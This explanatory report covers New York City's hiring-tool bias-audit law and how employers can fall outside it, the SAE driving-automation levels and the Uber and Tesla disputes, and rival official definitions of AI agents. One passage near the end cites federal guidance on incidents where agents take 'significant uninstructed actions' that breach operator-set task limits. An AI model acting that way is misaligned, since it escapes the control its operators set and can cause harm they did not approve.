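For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selected by the share for the most selected group to get the *impact ratio*. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that scored above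 the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 once it has published that figure. But under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies an investigation. Publishing a low ratio may therefore give evidence to people who want to sue the employer, which is a stronger reason to stay outside the law's scope than the price of an audit.

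### Three ways to be covered

The words "substantially assist" could describe almost any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The department, which enforces the law, narrowed them to three situations. An employer uses a covered tool if it:

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors considered;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
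- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered outputs used to "modify" such conclusions. A score that moves an applicant from fifth place to second on a recruiter's list modifies her conclusion without clearly overruling it, so the final rule probably doesn't cover the score unless it also has the most weight. The department said only that it revised the definition to ensure "greater focus".

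The hiring assistant from earlier sections is covered when it sends rejections by itself. It is also covered if a recruiter studies the top ten applicants and never looks at the rest, because the software alone rejected them. The department confirms that an employer needs an audit even for software that only screens résumés at an early stage. To avoid being covered, an employer has to consider something besides the score for every applicant it screens.

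The rule also limits the law to software in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their relative importance. A points formula written entirely by the personnel department is therefore exempt, even if it rejects people automatically. The EU similarly excludes hand-written rules from its definition of an AI system.

### Forty percent or thirty

An employer that combines an AI score with an interview and a written test can move outside New York City's hiring law by changing two of the weights. If the AI score counts for 40% of the total and the others for 30% each, the AI score has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. If the interview counts for 40% and the AI score and written test for 30% each, the employer doesn't need one, provided it never uses the AI score to overrule the result.

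| Applicant | AI score | Interview | Written test | Total with AI at 40% | Total with AI at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 73 |
| Ben | 60 | 80 | 70 | 69 | 71 |

Ana gets the job either way. The change moves each applicant's total by a tenth of the difference between their interview mark and their AI score, so it usually reorders only people whose totals were already close. An employer could also give all three criteria equal weight, since the AI score would then count no more than the others.

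An employer's stated weights can be misleading, because a criterion affects the ranking only if applicants' marks differ. Interviewers might give nearly everyone a mark in the seventies, while the AI scores span the whole scale. If applicants typically differ by 5 points in the interview and 20 in the AI score, the interview, weighted at 40%, changes the gap between their totals by 2 points, and the AI score, weighted at 30%, changes it by 6. The employer could truthfully say that the interview has the most weight, even though the AI score has three times as much effect on the totals.

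An employer could also have the software produce separate scores for skills, experience and "fit", weight each at 20%, and give the interview 40%. The software's scores would then make up 60% of the total, but on a literal reading of the rule, no single output would outweigh the interview. The department could treat the three scores as one output, though the rule doesn't require it to add them up.

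Many recruiters don't use numerical weights. They glance at a score, read a CV and form an impression. The employer then has to estimate how much the score mattered, and has an obvious reason to estimate low. Connecticut's law on such tools, which takes effect in October 2027, uses a less precise test. Employers there must disclose a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A score with 30% of the weight would probably qualify.

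### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), took place about four months after enforcement began. In it, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list based largely on where recent Cornell graduates had found work. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and removed documents unrelated to the law.

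Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. But 124 of the employers weren't advertising jobs in the city at the time, so they had no reason to post a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

These figures don't show that the remaining employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no documents can't tell whether the law required any. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. It may also have given notice by post or email, which the rule allows but the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't apply for jobs. Or the documents may have been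 online but hard to find. Students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average during a search, often without success.

The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it says little about shops or warehouses, and employers may have changed their practices since 2023.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, people who audit these tools said that many, perhaps most, fail that rule. Wright and colleagues suspect but can't prove that employers with bad results kept them private. Before the study began, one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in the city.

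Some employers had also posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on software. This is no defence, because sole reliance is only one of the three situations the law covers. The misunderstanding seems common. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes the law as applying to employers that depend solely on AI.

### The Comptroller's audit

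In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Some complaints may never have reached it, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's helpline, were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

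The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or followed its own enforcement workbook. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the department also made too little use of the technology office when deciding whether a tool met the definition.

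The 17 potential violations show that the department's checks were poor, but they provide almost no information about employers that avoid the law. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published bias audits, so they had accepted that the law might apply to them. The sample could not have included an employer that had quietly decided it was exempt.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools, which could show how much weight they give a score. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Wright and colleagues had thought the law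 gave the department no power to look for violations on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the law does allow this, but the department rarely did it.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and can issue subpoenas. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. With more staff and its own analysts, the department could now examine employers that have published nothing, which it declined to do systematically in 2025.

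### Exempt, adjusted or ignoring the law

An employer that posts no audit may never have been covered by the law, may have changed its practices so that the law no longer applies, or may be ignoring it. Some evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The law never applied | 23 of 26 employers that answered a survey said it didn't apply to them | How the employer used software before July 2023 |
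| The employer changed its use | One employer said it kept its tools out of hiring in New York | Weights and settings before and after the law |
| The employer ignored the law | Auditors had clients that withheld audits of covered tools | An unpublished audit, or a covered tool without one |

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, surveyed employers by email for Wright and colleagues' study. The survey can't distinguish between the first two explanations, because an employer that lowered a score's weight from 40% to 30% in June 2023 could truthfully say in November that the law didn't apply. The 26 employers that replied are also unlikely to be typical, because an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to reply.

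The second explanation also covers very different behaviour. The employer that kept its tools out of New York made a real change, and Columbia News Service's headline suggests that others did too. Wright and colleagues count this as a possible benefit of the law, since it gives employers a reason to ask whether they need such software. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the score to the interview is a much smaller change. An employer that rewrites its hiring policy while its recruiters keep following the score still falls under the definition, because the rule depends on how the employer uses the output. It belongs with the employers that ignore the law, although its paperwork would look the same as that of an employer that really changed.

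Nobody can estimate the size of the three groups from these data. Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use such tools, so even the number of employers that should have posted an audit is unknown.

### What lawyers advised

Law firms advise employers to check first whether their tools meet the law's definition. In *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023), Morgan Lewis told employers to establish whether they used a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment before planning an audit. In 2026 DLA Piper recommended analysing how each tool's output "is weighed and used in practice". This advice is sensible for an employer that wants to comply, but it would be equally useful to one that wants to avoid the law by giving a tool's output less weight.

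To explain why an employer would pay for an audit and then hide it, Wright and colleagues speculate that lawyers may privately advise clients to break the city's law because publishing a bad audit would be riskier. They calculate that fines of $1,500 a day could in theory reach $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination case could cost far more. Several auditors said that some clients had declined to publish audits of covered tools, but this doesn't establish what the clients' lawyers had told them.

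### Deciding in private

Employers have to interpret most laws for themselves, and New York City's hiring law is unusual mainly in how little they must disclose when they decide it doesn't apply to them. Such an employer doesn't have to record its reasons or tell the city or its applicants that it uses scoring software. In the EU, by contrast, a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk rules must document its reasoning and register the system.

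This secrecy weakens a system that relies on complaints. Applicants who don't know that software scored them won't know to complain, and those who do know can't tell how much the score affected the decision. The department would therefore receive few complaints whether most employers were exempt or most were breaking the law, so its statement that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance is not very reassuring.

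Wright and colleagues would remove most of the employer's discretion by having the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Alternatively, the city could keep the present definition and require employers that claim it doesn't apply to them to file a short statement naming the software and the weight of each criterion. Employers could still set the software's weight at 30%, but the department would know which ones had done so and could check their hiring records.

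## Driving automation levels and the carmakers who choose their own

Carmakers can decide how to classify their software that steers and brakes, much as New York City's employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their hiring software. The engineering standard J3016 sorts driving features into six levels. California uses these levels to decide which cars need a permit, and people who grade the autonomy of software agents often use them as a model. But a feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, and the standard contains no test that could prove a manufacturer wrong.

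### The six levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) with the International Organization for Standardization. The taxonomy divides up the *dynamic driving task*, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination.

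| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over when the system can't continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Human | Human | Human | Car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2: partial | System | Human | Human | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Human, when asked | Feature that drives in slow freeway traffic |
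| 4: high | System | System | System | Driverless airport shuttle |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Car that can drive wherever a typical person can |

Emergency braking stays at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment.

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the human is still driving and must be ready to correct it at any moment. In a Level 3 car, the human can stop watching the road as long as they respond when the car signals them to take over.

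A higher level does not mean a more advanced system. At Levels 1 to 4, a feature works only in conditions that its manufacturer specifies, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. An airport shuttle on a fenced track can be Level 4 because nobody needs to supervise it, while a car that can handle most of a busy city is Level 2 if somebody must supervise it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, since a feature may be switched off or unavailable. One car could have Level 2 highway assistance and Level 4 valet parking.

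### Why the manufacturer sets the level

According to J3016, no complete set of tests can determine a car's level, because a level describes what the human is supposed to be doing. A thousand miles of faultless driving can't establish whether the manufacturer expects someone to be watching. The level therefore depends on the *design intent*, which the manufacturer defines and explains to users in documents such as the owner's manual. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research group, similarly concluded in its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* that it could not classify a feature correctly without the manufacturer's description of how people should use it.

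Under this rule, a feature keeps its level even when the car or the human performs badly. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. A Level 5 car that gets stuck on one difficult road remains Level 5. A car designed for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 during testing, even though a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. The test driver example matters most to regulators because companies usually put a human supervisor in their automated cars when they first test them on public roads.

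### Uber refuses a permit

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that it had converted to drive themselves, with an employee in the driver's seat. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Twenty companies had one, but Uber had not applied. The same day, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to stop until it had a permit, in a letter reproduced in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016).

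The letter was addressed to Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who led Uber's self-driving work. Under state law, technology was autonomous if it could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski said that Uber's cars needed monitoring at all times and so were not autonomous. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which the DMV allowed on the road without a permit, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

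His reading would have made the test permit nearly pointless. The same statute allows testing only with a driver in the seat who is "monitoring the safe operation" of the vehicle. If monitoring took a car outside the definition, no company that obeyed this rule would have needed a permit. Levandowski's comparison with Tesla is harder to answer, because both companies' cars needed supervision. The clearest difference was in the companies' aims. Uber had announced it would use the rides to improve its "self-driving technology", while Tesla was selling driver assistance.

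On 16 December, Neri and Tigno (2016), lawyers in the attorney general's office, threatened to seek an injunction. On 21 December, without waiting for a court to settle the point, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, as DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016) reported. Bisnow's *Uber Halts Self-Driving Cars In San Francisco, Moves Program To Arizona* reported the DMV's narrow stated reason, that it had issued the registrations improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles.

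Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next day. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) advertised that the state required "no special permits or licensing". By March 2017, Uber was talking to California's DMV about applying for a permit, according to Fortune (2017).

The DMV said it could issue a permit in less than 72 hours, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). But a permit holder had to show that it could pay for damage. It also had to train its test drivers and report collisions and every time a driver disengaged the technology for safety reasons. According to Fortune (2016), Levandowski told reporters that he valued accident disclosure but that the rule "doesn't apply to us". Even if Uber obtained a permit later, it would not have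 to report its data from 2016.

### Tesla's two descriptions

Tesla held a California test permit in 2016, but its customers didn't need one to use Autopilot. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla classed its driving features, including a new one for city streets, as Level 2. It sold them as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, its website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which, taken literally, would be at least Level 4.

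The DMV challenged the advertising rather than the Level 2 classification. In July 2022, it accused Tesla of misleading consumers, according to TimesLIVE (2024), although the DMV's later press releases date its accusations to November 2023. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also invoked its right to free speech. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to Tesla's many warnings that drivers must supervise the car. They also said "capability" meant the cars would drive themselves in future, after software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case.

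After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found the names misleading. The decision, as quoted by Electrek (2026), placed Tesla's naming in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension began.

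Tesla had already renamed its more advanced product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla still asked a Los Angeles court that month to vacate the order (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

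The case did not threaten Tesla's Level 2 classification, because the DMV argued that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. For the same reason, they needed no permit. Tesla avoided the suspension by changing its advertising to match Level 2, and the DMV did not require any change to the software. This helps buyers, who now read that they have to supervise the car, but pedestrians still share the roads with the same cars.

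Customers have had less success. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not rule on whether the statement was true.

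### What the level changes

California has since written the SAE levels into its statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1315* (2026). The statute now defines an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that meets the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The table compares the duties that apply below Level 3 with those that apply at Level 3 and above.

| Duty | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| California permit | None | One to test, and a separate approval for public use |
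| Special insurance | None | $5 million |
| Reports on testing | None | Collisions and safety disengagements |
| Crash recording for public use | No special duty | Sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |
| Federal crash reports | Serious crashes | Serious crashes and many minor ones |

The federal crash-reporting rule comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued in 2021 and last substantially rewrote in June 2025. It applies to systems at Levels 2 to 5 that were in use within 30 seconds of the crash. For Level 2, companies must report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For Levels 3 to 5, they must also report less serious crashes, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000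 in property damage. For example, when a car scrapes a parked van and does $3,000 of damage without hurting anyone, its manufacturer must report the crash if the car was driving at Level 4 but not if it was at Level 2.

Regulators therefore see many of the small errors of automated cars but only the worst results of Level 2 systems. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's staff analysis *SB 1315* (2026) reports 392 crashes and six deaths in early data collected under the order. Tesla accounted for 273 of the crashes. This 70% share doesn't establish that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because the company had a very large number of cars with the system on the road, and they transmit data that helps it learn of crashes.

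Level 2 systems are still subject to federal safety law. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information about reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws. The agency is assessing whether the system can detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings. Unlike permitting, this kind of investigation starts after cars are on the road.

Liability is less closely tied to the level. At Level 2 the human is the driver, so a manufacturer can argue that the human should have prevented the crash. J3016 makes this argument easier, because a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. But it isn't a complete defence. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had reached for his phone. In 2026 Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops'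 *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A higher level doesn't automatically move responsibility to the manufacturer, either. California's statute still treats the person in the driver's seat of an autonomous vehicle as its operator, and J3016 states that its roles are technical rather than legal.

### Is it testing or assistance?

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that using design intent as a legal rule lets a company test automated driving on public roads while claiming to provide only driver assistance.

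Suppose two companies have identical software that can drive across a city but makes a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles. The first plans to run a taxi service without drivers, so its cars are Level 4 and it needs a permit, even though trained employees sit behind the wheel during tests. The second sells the software to the public as a Level 2 feature, tells buyers to watch the road, and uses recordings of their trips to improve the next version. It needs no permit and has fewer duties, even though the people supervising its software are untrained and it probably has many more cars.

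Tesla's defence of the word "capability" supports this criticism. If the cars were going to drive themselves after software updates, Tesla was arguably developing an automated system on public roads with its customers as supervisors. J3016 prohibits classifying a Level 4 design as Level 2 just because someone supervises it during testing. Tesla could answer that its customers were using a finished Level 2 feature, and that a future version would be a different feature with its own level. The standard refers to "production design intent" but does not explain how to classify a product that its manufacturer keeps updating towards a higher level.

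One defence of J3016 is that engineers wrote it as a vocabulary, not as a rule for issuing permits. J3016 "imposes no requirements" and advises against using "autonomous" or "self-driving" at all because people use the words inconsistently. Engineers have little reason to lie to each other about which role they designed for the driver, so classifying systems by intent works well enough among them. This is a good defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a state that adopts the definitions as law. It is also incomplete, since J3016 lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among its purposes.

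A stronger reply is that a supervising driver makes a car safer. The second company's software makes a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles, but most of these mistakes will be harmless if drivers catch them. A law that ignored the driver would treat a car with an attentive human the same as an empty one. It would also discourage manufacturers from keeping humans involved, which may be the safest design while the software is unreliable.

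People told to supervise an automated car do not always watch the road. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a trial in which Google let employees use its automated cars on the freeway part of their commute and told them to pay attention at all times. Cameras recorded some of them turning away from the wheel, including to look for a phone charger. In a test-track study at Virginia Tech, seven of twelve drivers watched a DVD during a three-hour trip, and drivers looked away from the road about a third of the time. The researchers had supplied the DVDs, food and reading material, so the study probably exaggerates how inattentive people are in traffic. The committee also cites research that found the opposite problem in cities, where Tesla's software was so unpredictable that supervising it increased drivers' workload and fatigue.

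Professional supervisors fail too. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

A supervising driver justifies lighter duties for a system only if the driver is actually supervising. A manufacturer's instructions are weak evidence of that. Eye-tracking cameras and records of how often drivers intervene would be much better. Yet companies must report safety disengagements when trained employees supervise a Level 4 test car, but not when customers supervise a Level 2 car.

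### Attempted repairs and SB 1315

SAE's 2021 revision did little to solve this problem. SAE International (2021) described the revision's main aim as clarifying the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, but the legal disputes have mostly been about the line between Level 2 and higher levels.

California's own fixes have mainly concerned what drivers know and do. A 2022 law, SB 1398, requires sellers to explain the limits of partial automation features and prohibits describing them in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. A 2024 law, SB 1313, bans devices that defeat a car's driver monitoring, such as steering wheel weights that mimic a driver's hand. The state also added the SAE levels to its permit law, which makes Uber's argument harder to repeat because J3016 states that a test driver does not turn a Level 4 design into Level 2. The same change strengthens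 Tesla's position, because a feature that is Level 2 by design now clearly falls outside the permit rules.

SB 1315 of 2026 would have added rules for driver assistance itself. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who also wrote the failed bill on agentic AI, introduced it as an insurance measure that would have stopped insurers from charging people more for declining to use automated driving features. The Senate passed that version 38–0, according to We Vote Project's *Drive My Car Act*.

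In the Assembly, Cabaldon replaced the insurance rules with a ban on software updates that take away a driver's ability to drive manually. The June text called both Level 2 and Level 3 features "advanced autonomous driving systems". The transportation committee's staff objected that this amounted to calling "virtually every new vehicle on the road today" autonomous, the same confusion the legislature had tried to prevent in 2022. They also warned that drivers might be able to refuse necessary security updates.

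The 24 June version followed most of their advice. It used the term "advanced driver assistance system" and limited the term to Level 2. It also required manufacturers to let drivers switch off driver assistance or autonomous technology in conditions where they could previously drive manually. Prosecutors could have sought up to $25,000 per violation. The DMV would also have had to consider adding driving test questions about the difference between Level 2 and higher levels, and about a driver's liability while such a system is on.

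The new definition still contradicted itself. It described a driver assistance system as a vehicle "equipped with autonomous technology" that meets Level 2, but the next clause defined autonomous technology as Level 3, 4 or 5. Under a literal reading, an ordinary Level 2 car would not have qualified. A court would probably have disregarded the mistake, but a manufacturer facing a fine could have raised it.

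In August, the bill was on the same list of costly measures as SB 1106, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Agenda* (2026). Unlike SB 1106, it went on to the full Assembly. On 30 August, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where it remained when the two-year session ended. Even if the bill had passed, manufacturers would have chosen their own levels, and a company selling Level 2 software would not have had to apply to the DMV for a permit or send it reports from the road.

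## Standards bodies and official frameworks for software agents

California based a permit rule on an engineering vocabulary for cars. Standards bodies and government agencies have been writing similar vocabularies for software agents, most of them voluntary so far. Their definitions of an agent and of autonomy differ, so a vendor can often pick the one that suits its product.

### ISO's broad agents and narrow autonomy

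The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards that companies use worldwide. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that responds to its environment and "takes actions to achieve its goals". An entity is automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The definition does not require a language model, a plan or access to other software.

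The standard may count a program as an agent even if it does nothing that most people would call acting. Its definition of a task treats "cognitive" work as action and gives ranking as an example. On a literal reading, a program that takes in job applications and ranks them is an agent, even if a recruiter makes every decision.

The definition of autonomy in ISO/IEC 22989 is much narrower. An autonomous system can change "its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight, and a system constrained by any of these is *heteronomous*. Suppose the hiring assistant from earlier sections rejects applicants all night with nobody watching. It is not autonomous in this sense, because the employer told it to fill three posts and it cannot give itself a different goal. The European Commission considers the same assistant autonomous enough for the AI Act even when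 it only suggests a ranking. The vendor could truthfully tell a customer that its product is "not autonomous as defined in ISO/IEC 22989", which many customers would find more reassuring than they should.

The ISO/IEC standard uses "automation" to mean how much a system does by itself, and grades it on a scale from none to full automation, at which a system carries out its whole mission without outside help. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses "full autonomy" to mean the fifth level of this scale, and calls a system that changes its own goals "the domain of science fiction".

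### NIST describes agents by their parts

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which the US standards institute NIST published in January 2026, defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software", the program around the model that gives it tools for taking discretionary actions. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for such systems, whereas the OECD reserves "agentic AI" for co-ordinated groups of agents.

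The institute asked only about agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and it excluded chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously. A chatbot that searches the web falls outside the request because it doesn't alter the pages it reads, although the July version of California's SB 1106 might have covered it. The hiring assistant falls within the request once it can email applicants. The trading program from the SB 1106 comparison does not, regardless of how much money it can lose, because it contains no generative model. These distinctions have little effect for now, since the request only set the scope of a consultation and imposed no duties.

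In February NIST launched a programme covering agent standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research into security and identity, according to its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists NIST's contributions as meetings, studies of gaps in existing standards, and voluntary guidelines "to inform industry-led standardization". Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents to the January request wanted the government to promote standards and offer practical guidance. NIST has also started a series on how to identify and authorise agents, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

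In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). This probably explains why *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, defines "SI agents". These are SI systems that take in information from their surroundings and act there by themselves "in service of a specified goal". The agencies keep the January description of a model with scaffolding but say that agents "typically" have these parts, so a product without a generative model might now count as an agent.

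Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a vendor could argue that guidance on "SI agents" does not apply to its ordinary office assistant. The order makes that argument weak, but a customer whose contract refers to federal guidance on "AI agents" may still have to explain why the newer documents apply. The new wording could also spread, because NIST (2026) intends its draft terminology for attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" to inform other standards. NIST released the draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December.

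The October guidance also makes ISO's idea of autonomy seem less far-fetched. In it, NIST, NSA and CISA give advice on incidents in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on a task. Such an agent has arguably changed its own domain of use, even if only until someone stops it.

### Singapore separates permissions from autonomy

Some governments have written documents specifically about agents. China has its Implementation Opinions on Intelligent Agents, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and relies on common features instead. Agents usually have some ability to plan and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. IMDA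 gives searching the web as an example of an action, so the chatbot that falls outside NIST's request could qualify as an agent under this framework. IMDA accepts that some agents run on fixed rules but concentrates on those built on language models.

The table applies three of these definitions to the same products.

| Product | ISO/IEC | NIST, January 2026 | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that only ranks applicants | Yes, on a literal reading | No: it changes nothing outside itself | No: it does not plan |
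| Chatbot that searches the web | Probably | Outside the request | Yes, if it plans several searches |
| Deterministic trading program | Yes | No: it has no generative model | Yes, but not the framework's focus |
| Hiring assistant that emails rejections | Yes | Yes | Yes, with less autonomy if its steps are fixed |

The more useful part of Singapore's framework is its distinction between an agent's *action-space*, the range of actions it is permitted to take, and its autonomy, the degree to which it decides when and how to act. The action-space depends mainly on the agent's tools. An agent confined to a sandbox or given read-only access to a database has a small one. Autonomy depends on whether the agent follows a detailed procedure or its own judgment, and on how closely people are involved. An agent that operates a whole computer through its screen and browser has a very large action-space,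 even if its owner makes it follow a strict procedure.

Singapore's IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deploying it, to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the approvers are still reviewing those actions carefully. Its framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A vendor therefore gains little in Singapore by arguing that its product is not an agent.

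### One coding agent at two levels

The authority cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* for its account of human involvement. In that paper, Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy based on the role an agent leaves to its user. Safin and Balta illustrate the levels with examples from public administration. The examples below apply them to a coding agent.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
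|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer asks for one function at a time and decides what comes next |
| 2 | Collaborator | The developer and the agent edit the same code and pass tasks back and forth |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the planning and asks the developer which approach to take |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work but waits for approval before consequential steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes, tests and releases code while the developer watches and can intervene |

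Suppose a company gives two of its teams the same coding agent, with the same model and the same kinds of tools. The team that runs the payment system makes the agent wait before every release until a developer has read the changes, so its developers are approvers and the agent is at Level 4. The team that maintains the canteen's online menu lets the agent release code overnight and gives a developer a log and a stop button, so that developer is an observer and the agent is at Level 5.

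The canteen team could move its agent to Level 4 by switching on one setting. The model's developer does not control that setting, so it could not say which level the model has. The company could, but the level might change later the same day. Under the SAE driving levels, by contrast, the manufacturer fixes a feature's level when it designs the feature.

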